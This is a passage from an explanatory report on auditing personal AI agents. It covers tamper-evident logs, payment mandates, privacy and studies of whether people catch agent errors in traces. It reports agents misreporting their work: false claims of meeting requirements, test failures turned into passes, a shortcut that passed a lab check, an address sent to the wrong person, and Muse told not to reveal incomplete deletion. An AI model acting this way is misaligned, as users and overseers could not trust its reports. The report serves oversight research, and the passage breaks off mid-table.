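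The columns come from different sources. The software can copy the time and arguments directly, while "Delivered" is the marketplace's response. The last column requires an interpretation of what the agent was trying to do. If the model supplies that interpretation, the column is a self-report within the log.

Some logs would be too sparse to help Nina. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined AIMS, a draft standard for agents' identities and permissions from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft's minimum log fields include the action an agent requested, but not arguments such as a message's recipient. A log with only these fields could show that Nina's agent had sent two messages, but not who received them or that they contained her address.

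### What makes a log usable as evidence

A log can settle a dispute only if it is complete, identifies the right agent and user, and has not been altered. The agent must also be unable to change it, and someone must keep it long enough and be able to read it. Logs fail on each of these points.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 widely used frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three kept a log and only added entries to it, but they wrote the log themselves, so an outsider would still have to trust the framework. The other 13 had no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company also found no framework that passed.

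How much this matters depends on whose conduct is in dispute. If Nina wants to know whether the model made a mistake, a log from the surrounding software is fairly independent of the model. If she suspects that the company designed the agent to favour its own interests, the company's log is much weaker evidence.

SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, produced incomplete logs without anyone tampering with it. It accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected some calls for another reason, with the same result. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had gaps from one cause or the other. Overall, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 records they had not altered were misleading, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader couldn't have told from any one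 record whether it was misleading.

Completeness matters more for some questions than others. Entry 4, if genuine, is enough to prove that Nina's agent gave Omar her address. To show that nobody else received it, she needs a record of every message. Zhao makes the same distinction about agents in general, saying that one violation can disprove a claim that an agent always follows a rule, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no action is missing from the record.

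Zhao illustrates other failures with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The mail gateway, which handles all external email, recorded four messages with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent might have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person might have sent it from the same account. Personal agents often act from their users' accounts, which creates the same ambiguity. Muse wrote to the keyboard's buyer as Robb, so the account name alone couldn't show whether Muse or Robb had written.

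The firm also lost an hour of its approval records while moving them to new storage. An investigator could find no approval for an email sent in that hour, but someone might have given one. Zhao therefore calls the case undecidable and treats the lost records as a separate failing. A user may also need an old log if harm appears long after the agent acted.

Finally, a company can keep records for years in a form that is useless to the person they concern. Meta's *Data logs* (2025) describes how the company spent several years adapting its systems to make some of its internal records available to users. Meta stores these records in large tables, typically divided by date. To collect one person's rows, its software might have to search through the rows of more than three billion other people, and each row must then be reformatted so that an ordinary reader can understand it. Even a readable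 log helps only if people find the errors in it.

### Hash chains and signatures

Software can make later changes to a log detectable with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

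h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

The software combines a fixed value, h(0), with the first entry to get h(1), then combines h(1) with the second entry to get h(2), and so on. Anyone who has the log can check it by repeating the calculation and comparing the results with the stored codes.

A toy version shows what happens when someone changes an entry. Suppose each entry is a number, h(0) is 0, and H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. Someone then changes entry 4 from 58 to 53 to hide that Omar received the address.

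| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 58, changed to 53 | 89 | 84 |
| 5 | 21 | 44 | 09 |
| 6 | 77 | 85 | 40 |

If the stored codes are unchanged, the check fails at entry 4, where it gives 84 instead of 89. But someone with full control of the log can also replace the last three codes, and the altered log will then pass. To detect this, Nina needs a copy of the original final code, 85, kept where that person can't change it.

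*aiAuthZ (2026)*, a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, uses a chain like this with SHA-256. It also numbers the entries, so the check can distinguish a missing entry from a changed one. Operators can copy the latest code to outside storage that allows additions but not changes.

A digital signature is evidence of who approved the log. The signer uses a secret key to sign the latest code, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder without the secret key can't sign a rewritten log. But the company that writes the log may also hold the key, in which case it could rewrite the log and sign it again.

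The company can close that gap by giving the latest code to another party. Dai and colleagues used a public timestamping service for this, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. The other party doesn't need to see the log, since the code alone is enough to reveal a later change. It also reveals whether the last few entries have been removed, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. But if the company sends a code only once a day, it could change that day's entries before sending it.

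### An intact log can still be false

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including falsehoods. To demonstrate this, Dai and colleagues added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. In 14 runs they made aider omit the model's reply from the log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

The same would happen if the software running Nina's agent had never recorded the message to Omar. The remaining five entries would form a valid chain, the company's signature would be genuine, and another party's copy would match. A "tamper-evident" log therefore lets people detect changes made after it was written, provided someone outside holds a copy of the latest code, but it can still omit things the agent did.

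Dai and colleagues kept a second record outside the agent's software so that they could find missing and invented log entries. It covered the messages passing to and from the model, the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Anything that appeared in only one of the two records needed explaining. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the records detected 64 of 66 alterations to logs. Checking 84 unaltered logs for invented content produced no false alarms.

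In a harder case, the agent's software changed a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the log received it. The second record of the model's messages therefore contained the same false result. But the record of programs included the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this revealed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide. A second record is most useful when it is made close to where an action has its effect.

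These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes on computers the researchers controlled. A Muse user can't install a second recorder in Meta's data centre, but they can look for records at the companies that receive the agent's messages and payments.

### Receipts and payment authorisations

| Record | Usually written by | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | The marketplace | What a buyer received | Whether the user or the agent wrote it |
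| Sent-mail folder | The email provider | What left the account | Messages that the agent later deleted |
| Receipt | The merchant | The item, price and date | Whether the user approved the purchase |
| Bank statement | The bank | The amount and who received it | What the money bought |
| Signed payment authorisation | A wallet or payment service | Which payment the user approved | Whether the user understood it |

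Such a record is better evidence if neither the agent nor its developer can alter it. An agent with permission to delete email could remove its messages from the sent folder, although the recipients would still have them. In Robb's case, Meta ran both the agent, Muse, and the marketplace, so the marketplace's message history was independent of Muse but not of Meta.

Zhao gives an example of three records that agree. The firm's authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that an employee had approved sending a particular file to a particular recipient. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and one second after that, the gateway recorded delivery of a file with the same hash to the same recipient. Because these records came from separate systems, they are good evidence that the employee approved this email before the agent sent it.

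For another email, the agent's log contained only a confirmation from its own chat window. The server had no matching approval, so the email broke the firm's rule. The employee may well have clicked "yes", but the log doesn't show that the click covered this file and this recipient. The AIMS draft likewise states that such confirmations are not authorisation by themselves.

When an agent shops for someone, a signed payment authorisation ties the user's approval to details such as the merchant and the price. Google called these authorisations "mandates" when it announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. One kind records the user's approval of a particular basket of goods, and another records instructions the user gives in advance for purchases made while they are away. If an agent spends $90 on an authorisation for $60, anyone who compares the payment with the mandate can see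 the mismatch without relying on the agent's account, but the mandate can't show that $60 was a good price.

Current consumer products have parts of this. Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates a single-use card number, so a charge to that number should belong to one purchase. OpenAI's Wallet lets people complete purchases in ChatGPT after approving them. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* on 2 December that Wallet was becoming available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers in the United States.

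Users can check some of the companies' claims against outside records. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), the user must approve every purchase. A user could compare Muse's charges on a bank statement with a list of approvals. If the list is complete, a charge without a matching approval would contradict the claim. If every charge has a match, that would support the claim, but less strongly if Meta's software wrote the list than if the payment company did.

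### Linking a report to the log

Few people will compare a whole log with a bank statement after every errand. Agents could make checking easier by linking each claim in a report to the tool call behind it. Suppose Nina's agent had written a slightly longer report:

| Claim | Linked entry | Does the entry support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana agreed to pay $40." | 1 | Yes |
| "She'll collect it between 7 and 8." | 3 | It supports the arrangement, not the collection |
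| "I told Omar that the desk was sold." | 4 | No, the message contains only the address |

With the links, Nina can check three entries and ignore the rest. She can also see when a linked entry doesn't support the claim. But if the report left out the last claim, she would have no link to entry 4 and no reason to open it. So the software would also need to list important actions that the report never mentions, such as messages containing an address.

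Letting the model create the links would be risky. Dai and colleagues asked three language models questions about coding runs and had them quote the passages their answers relied on. Software then traced each passage to its writer. Depending on the model, between 41% and 69% of the quotations came from something other than the agent's own words. The models overestimated this share by 18 to 55 percentage points. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted were not in the material.

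A link can look like proof but lead only to an earlier statement by the same agent. Software could prevent this by creating the links itself and showing who wrote each passage. Dai and colleagues' labelling rule did this reasonably well, agreeing with human annotators on 82 of 100 quotations. However, they used it to study readers, not to build reports for consumers.

### From a policy proposal to products

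The policy proposal for such records goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which described three measures. Identifiers would let a bank or website know that it was dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would let companies stop clear violations as they happened, without necessarily storing anything. Activity logs would help investigators find out afterwards what an agent had done and who was responsible.

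Chan and colleagues wanted logs from both the company that runs an agent and the providers of the services it uses, since each sees something different. The logs were intended more for regulators and investigators than for individual users, and Chan and colleagues called for further research before anyone adopted the measures. *Governing AI Agents (2025)* adds that agents have an advantage over human agents because developers can design them to record their own activities automatically, but that visibility remained limited in practice.

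All three measures now exist in some form. Companies have created registries of agents, and Muse's Sentinel and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode check actions as they happen. The AIMS draft requires tamper-evident logs, and an international standard on logging by AI systems had reached its final draft by the end of August 2026. Independent records are most clearly missing, judging from the 16 frameworks in Dai and colleagues' audit.

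Meta promises an audit trail for Muse that includes every permission the user has approved. The user can also watch Muse browse the web and can take over from it. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* reports that people can view session logs in a file browser and export copies of Muse's files. An exported copy could protect a user against later changes to the originals, but it would include any gaps already there. In its UK announcement, Meta doesn't say which part of the system writes the record or how a user could detect a missing entry.

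According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what the agent is doing. Dots can also message the user about their progress and ask for decisions. A user who wakes up to an unexpected purchase still needs a record from the night before, because a live view helps only while someone is watching.

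ChatGPT users can export their data (OpenAI, *Data controls in ChatGPT*). Ordinary chats stay in the account until the user or a workspace's retention policy deletes them (OpenAI, *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*). If an agent has only said in a chat that it cancelled a subscription, saving the chat preserves that statement but doesn't make it better evidence that the cancellation happened.

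Deleting a chat can also destroy useful evidence. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, the company schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has a reason to keep them, such as a legal obligation. Its support staff can't recover deleted chats for the user.

People can run OpenClaw on their own computers, so they don't have to ask a company for the records stored there. But an agent with access to those files might be able to change them. Saving a copy somewhere the agent can't reach would help.

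### Record-keeping duties and consumer access in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. After a postponement in 2026, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Companies that provide or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

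Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does. An agent that ranks job applicants for an employer could qualify, while one that sells a desk or books a hotel normally would not. Zhao also points out that the logging article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a system could record its events and still leave a dispute about approval unresolved.

The logging duty gives consumers no right to read the logs. They have a better chance under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's logs may count as personal data. If they do, Nina could request the entries about her even though her agent isn't high-risk.

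The data Nina received might still be poor evidence. A right to a copy of existing data doesn't require the company to record every tool call or to keep the log in case of a dispute. The company also has to consider other people's rights, so it might remove parts of Dana's and Omar's messages. Even if the company had used a hash chain, Nina might be unable to recalculate it without the original entries.

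### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log that can show that an agent misused an address has to contain the address or something that identifies it. Over a year, a personal agent's log could reveal where its user shops, whom they write to and when they are away. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents do most of what people used to do themselves, information about the agents is almost the same as information about their users. They warn that governments or the companies running agents could abuse such records for surveillance.

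An action log also records other people's information. Omar asked about a desk, and Nina's log now contains his message. Muse can collect even more about other people in its memory. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* describes an hourly routine that lets Muse build a separate page on anyone its user knows. These pages are memories, not action logs, but Muse builds them from the same messages and errands. Meta says it doesn't link what Muse learns about non-users from outside sources to any Meta account.

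Users may also think they have deleted more than they have. Business Today, citing an investigation by TIME, reports that asking Muse to forget something doesn't necessarily remove the original message, and that Muse has instructions not to draw attention to this. Meta says users can reset Muse to delete all their data. That could delete too much for someone in a dispute with a buyer, because it would presumably also erase the record of what the agent did.

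One compromise is to log less detail, such as "sent home address to Omar" without the address itself. That would tell Nina enough to object, but if the agent had sent the wrong address, only the full text would show the mistake. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount of detail to the risk and limiting who can see it, for example by giving researchers only totals and investigators only the records they can justify requesting. Zhao proposes that the second, independent record contain only the fields needed to check a particular claim.

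Software can also delete the content of an old entry without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* calculates the chain from the decision and a hash of the content, so it can later erase the content and still show when an agent acted and whether it had permission. Anyone who kept a copy of the content could prove that it matches the hash. But the hash may not hide predictable content such as a street address, because anyone who can see the hash could try every address in a town until one matched. Adding a secret random value to the content before hashing it would prevent this.

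Encryption involves a similar trade-off. Business Today reports that Meta plans to introduce encryption that would prevent even its own staff from reading Muse's data. If it covers the logs, it would keep Nina's messages private from Meta, but the company would need her to give it access to her log before it could use the log to explain why a stranger had her address.

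## Whether people find errors in traces

Nina's log had only six entries, so she could easily find the one in which her agent sent her address to Omar. Real runs can produce far more text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question.

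Products usually show people a trace, which combines logged actions with the agent's commentary, summaries and screenshots. A trace may contain everything a user needs to catch a mistake, but the user has to find the right passage and recognize that something is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do this by having them review agents' work, some of which had gone wrong.

### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

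*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used AI agents before. Magentic-UI shows its plan, describes each action and the reason for it, summarizes groups of actions and stores screenshots. Users can also watch the browser live and take control of it.

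The formative study looked at how people check an agent's work with these existing tools. Participants ran three errands at once and could change the plan, step in or try again, so the results measure how well the person and the agent did together.

| Errand | Completed attempts | Wrong | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 | An extra dish never reached the cart |
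| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 | The agent didn't scroll to the appetizer section |
| Compare annual passes with day tickets at an aquarium | 12 | 10 | The agent estimated a price it couldn't find |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Looking at the cart in the browser would have revealed the mistake.

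For the aquarium errand, the agent had to calculate how much a family with two young children would save over four visits. For six participants, it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of those three ended up with the correct answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three wanted to handle this differently. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents had separate prices. Only two participants learned of this assumption, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

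Some participants saw the problem but couldn't fix it, so the figure of 10 wrong attempts out of 12 doesn't measure the share of errors that people overlooked. The researchers also chose errands on which the agent sometimes failed, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents fail in general.

Few participants read the trace from beginning to end. Many focused on the final answer, and some looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. Checking this way can catch an absurd price but not a wrong estimate that seems plausible. Three people had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check. One of them said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

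### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways to present a run. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. A checklist showed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example, that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

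Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the formative study, judged whether an agent's answers were correct. They were given summaries that the researchers had prepared by hand from real runs, and the full trace was always available next to them. Each type of summary came with three answers, two of them wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
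|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best, but people using it still missed about a third of the wrong answers. Its advantage over the flowchart is uncertain. Each was tested with 23 judgements, so the true rate of catching wrong answers could be from about 22% to 59% with the flowchart and from 45% to 81% with the checklist. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the same 12 people made all the judgements.

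Each type of summary also had its own set of questions, so the checklist's questions may have been easier. With the checklist, people spent about two minutes longer on each answer and consulted the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some consulted it because the checklist confused them without the context of the run. This extra reading may have helped them as much as the checklist itself.

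Participants liked the original Magentic-UI trace least on average. But those who ranked the displays by how well they helped with checking put it first, because it had the most detail. People may therefore want a full record available even if they would rather not read it.

### The same number of errors found, with more confidence

For the controlled study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Each item linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also search the web, and the researchers asked them to spend about five minutes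 on each answer.

Hedges' *g* in the table is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, then reduced slightly to correct for small samples. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
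| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

These intervals are very wide. The one for accuracy is compatible with a moderate loss or a large gain. The time saved in finding errors could be due to chance. Only the interval for confidence in wrong answers excludes zero, and only barely.

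The small gain in accuracy did not come from finding more errors. Participants made 48 judgements with each interface, and the published averages imply how these divided up:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Total judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The new interface did better only because nobody who used it rejected a correct answer. Across both, people caught 26 of 48 wrong answers (54%), though the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 67%.

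Confidence was also a worse guide to accuracy with the new interface. When people accepted an answer after reading the standard trace, their average confidence was 5.0 if the answer was right and 3.6 if it was wrong, so feeling unsure was a good reason to look again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so people felt about equally sure of right and wrong answers. A display that has this effect harms calibration, even if people like using it. Each average comes from 11 to 24 judgements, though, so chance may explain part of the change.

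A catch rate of 54% still makes a review worth something. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a user accepts every right answer and 46% of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.46) ≈ 0.95

The review removed about half of the risk. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because the participants knew their task was to judge the answers, and half of those answers were wrong. Someone whose agent is usually right has less reason to stay alert. The participants could also redo the search in the browser, and many did. If people need to do this to catch half of the errors, they lose much of the time they hoped to save by delegating.

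### Why wrong answers pass a review

When participants compared the flowcharts, citations and checklists, those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent had visited the right website and its directory of people, which seemed logical. But an agent can visit the right website and still misread the page.

A sensible process is weak evidence if most failed runs also look sensible. Suppose that 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come from a process that looks reasonable. If half of all answers are right, seeing such a process raises the chance that this one is right to only 54%:

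0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Plausible plans similarly misled people before an agent had started work. A flowchart may make the problem worse because it shows the overall route but not how the agent carried out each step. This would fit the low rate at which people caught errors with the flowchart, though its questions may also have been harder.

Supporting evidence can reassure people even if they don't examine it closely. Some participants cited the screenshots as a reason for accepting a wrong answer, and several didn't open all of them. In the controlled study, people often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. For example, an agent might add up the cost of aquarium tickets correctly but use the wrong ticket price.

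The green ticks could also be wrong, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based them on the trace. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick, which made the agent's own claim look independently checked. The researchers suspect that this contributed to people's overconfidence. One participant noticed that a tick made the system look completely certain, with no way to express doubt.

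Other errors are hard to find because they are omissions. If an agent never opens the appetizer section of a recipe site, the trace has no entry for that section. A reader can notice the gap only by thinking about what a thorough search would have included. In the controlled study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task, but they often couldn't tell what it had missed.

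A list of assumptions can reveal some of these gaps, and two participants used one to find errors. However, an assumption may depend on a trivial detail such as a website's layout. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user was a Washington resident when it looked up prices at a children's museum, which showed them all on one page, but consistently assumed the opposite at the aquarium, where claiming residency meant ticking a box. Someone who read only one of these traces would have seen nothing unusual.

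### Tools designed to make traces clearer

Peng and Li built a prototype, AgentTrace, after their interviewees asked to see what an agent had changed. It has five views: a timeline, the files and services the agent touched, the permissions it used, the reason for each action, and the changes that remain after the task. If someone deleted an agent, the last view would show them which files, credentials and background programs the agent had left behind.

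Twelve people tested a mockup of the prototype on three prepared scenarios. In one, the agent completed its task but left a network connection open and a program running in the background. Participants reviewed each scenario both with AgentTrace and with an ordinary summary and simplified log. They answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace, compared with 61.3% with the summary and log. Their average score for finding risky actions was 3.8 out of 5 with AgentTrace and 2.1 without it. For identifying what they would need to inspect or undo, they averaged 3.4 out of 4 with AgentTrace and 1.6 without it.

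This is the clearest sign here that a better display can help people find problems. AgentTrace may have helped because it gathers changes to a computer in one place, and participants were looking for such changes. With the ordinary summary, they often noticed that the agent had installed software but missed that it had edited settings or left a program running.

The test was favourable to AgentTrace in several ways. Peng and Li put the risky actions into the scenarios themselves, and their design allows the timeline to highlight such actions, which a real tool would first have to detect. Participants also saw every scenario twice, so they could remember things from the first viewing, although the researchers varied the order. The published scores don't show how often people flagged harmless actions, which would matter to a user who reads a new trace every day.

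Participants also rated their ability to judge the agent appropriately higher, at an average of 5.2 out of 7 instead of 3.3. Peng and Li call this "calibrated trust", but people's ratings of themselves don't show whether their trust is calibrated. In the controlled study of Magentic-UI, for example, people became more confident without finding more errors.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built AgentGUI, a program for people who run several agents for hours at a time. It shows the agents as workers in a pixel-art office and separates their reasoning, tool calls, files and use of time. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two research runs, one with AgentGUI and one with the standard viewer for the same kind of agent. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the standard viewer, a 38% reduction (p = 0.023). They also answered more questions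 correctly with AgentGUI (93% compared with 80%), although one very low score with the standard viewer contributed to this gap.

Participants answered factual questions about the run, such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced, and got hints about where to look. They didn't have to decide whether the agent had done good work. Faster lookup could help a user who already suspects that an agent sent their address to someone, but a user with no suspicion wouldn't know to ask. Even at the faster speed, answering 14 questions would take 21 minutes.

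Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel, pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps, then shows the formula it used and explains it. The user can ask questions, correct that step, or try an alternative without losing the original. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested Pista with 16 people, mostly graduate students. Each did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that applied all its changes at once and then summarized them.

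Participants met almost the same share of the task requirements with Pista (53%) as without it (50%). They found 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, but the study was small, so this difference may be due to chance. These counts include issues that the tool detected. Sabouri and colleagues don't report how many issues there were to find, so the share that people missed is unknown.

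The clearest gain was in how people explained the agent's work afterwards. Their explanations included an average of 4.38 details, such as steps, formulas and reasons, with Pista and 2.94 without it (p = 0.015). Participants also said they trusted Pista more, and one said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Sabouri and colleagues regard the higher trust as a benefit of taking part in the work. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly any better, so the extra trust wasn't a response to better results.

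The four tools improved different things:

| Tool | Speed | Understanding | Confidence or trust | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked checklist (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Possibly faster | Not measured | Higher, especially when wrong | 13 of 24 wrong answers, same as without it |
| AgentTrace (Peng and Li) | Not reported | 85% of questions correct instead of 61% | Higher | 3.8 out of 5 instead of 2.1 |
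| AgentGUI (Zhao and colleagues) | 38% less time per question | 93% of questions correct instead of 80% | Not reported | Not tested |
| Pista (Sabouri and colleagues) | Not reported | Richer explanations | Higher | 2.12 issues instead of 1.75 |

The people who designed each tool also tested it, and none of the studies had more than 16 participants. People found facts faster or more accurately when a tool displayed those facts. There is much less evidence that they got better at judging whether the agent's result was right, which usually requires information from outside the trace.

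### How experienced developers check

Outside experiments, people have to fit reviews into a working day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Sixteen of the 17 used agents at work several times a week, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years, so they were better prepared than most people to find an agent's mistakes.

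Before an agent started, the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study restricted what it could do or worked on a plan with it. They monitored it while it ran and reviewed its work afterwards. But they found it difficult to review code an agent had written, and some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

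Relying on tests is sensible if the tests cover what matters and the agent ran them. Some of the false reports in SWE-chat showed that either condition can fail. The interviews don't show how many errors the developers' shortcuts let through, because the researchers didn't compare what the developers accepted with what the agents had done. People who send an agent on personal errands rarely have anything like tests to rely on.

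### Whether users can be the safeguard

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, argue that companies rely too much on users to catch agents' failures. A pause button, for example, does little for users who can't tell when to press it. They say people can supervise an agent only if they understand what it can do, see enough of its work, have real control over it and can step in before harm is done. If companies make users responsible without meeting these conditions, users become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others largely caused. Robb, who had clicked "allow always", risked being blamed in this way.

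Passi also co-wrote the interview study with developers, so the two works aren't fully independent. But much of the evidence in *The Oversight Fallacy* comes from a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's check.

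The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. This supports keeping traces, because the result alone would have given them false confidence in the agent's next analysis. It is weaker evidence that ordinary users could find such a shortcut, because the reviewers were experts who had decided in advance how the agent should do the work and whose job was to find its mistakes.

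Even experts can miss an error when the output looks normal. A researcher in the laboratory said that data can shift by one video frame when it moves between two programming languages, because one counts from zero and the other from one. The code still runs and the chart looks plausible, but every label is on the wrong frame.

Designers of trace tools are more hopeful about what users can do. Peng and Li want traceability to be a central requirement for agents with wide access. Sabouri and colleagues argue that people should take part in decisions as the agent makes them, because a mistake that is easy to see at one step may be invisible in the finished work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that ordinary traces create "an illusion of accountability", but still think displays could direct people to the right details.

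AgentTrace is the best support for the designers' position. If its results held up with real runs and ordinary users, people could find many unwanted changes that a summary hides. Pista is much weaker support for the argument for taking part, because people understood more but the work hardly improved. Taking part also requires the user to be present, but in the formative study of Magentic-UI, eight of the 12 participants said they wanted to leave the agent running and return later.

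The controlled study supports the critics' central claim. Its participants had experience with agents, enough time, web access and explicit instructions to judge the answer, yet they accepted 22 of 48 wrong answers. Few Muse users will review an errand under such good conditions. But the study doesn't show that user review is worthless, because the participants rejected the other 26.

The study also raises doubts about a remedy from the critics Passi and Singh, who recommend letting users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. The new Magentic-UI interface offered something similar by linking each requirement and assumption to the trace. Participants appreciated the links but caught no more wrong answers. This was one small study, and a better version might still help, but making a trace easier to navigate may not be enough if its contents look convincing.

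Their other recommendations don't depend on users reading traces. They want organizations that adopt agents to obtain access to incident records and the right to an independent review, and to give staff the time, training and authority to act on what they find. An employer could do this for its employees, but someone who installs a personal agent at home has no such organization, so most of these duties would have to fall on the company that provides the agent or on an outside body that can examine its records.

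## Deciding how much to check and how much to delegate

Reviewing an agent's work takes time and still misses many errors, so people who use agents at home have to decide which errands to check.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if the loss it prevents on average is larger than its cost:

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent has made a harmful error, *h* is the chance that the review catches it, and *L* is the loss the user avoids if it does. The cost of the review, *c*, includes the value of the user's time.

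Suppose the chance of an error (*p*) is 2%, the chance that a review catches it (*h*) is 50%, and the review costs $1 (*c*), which is roughly four minutes for someone who values their time at $15 an hour. The review saves 40 cents on average if an error would cost $40, and $5 if an error would cost $500, so it is worth doing only in the second case. It breaks even when an error would cost $100.

*L* includes only what the review can still prevent. Nina is the seller whose agent sent her address to a man who wasn't buying her desk. If she reads the log the next day, she can change the permission before her next sale, but she can't take back the address. Reading the message before the agent sent it would have been worth far more.

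Users rarely know *p* and *h*, but they can try several values. If the agent might fail 10% of the time instead of 2%, the break-even point falls from $100 to $20, so it makes sense to check a new agent even on fairly cheap errands. Reviews can also do harm, because people sometimes reject good work. If a reviewer needlessly redoes one in twelve correct bookings, at $3 each, the original break-even point rises to about $125.

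A quick check of one detail is often a better use of time than a full review. The table uses invented figures for four errands:

| What the user checks | *p* | *h* | *L* | *c* | Average saving |
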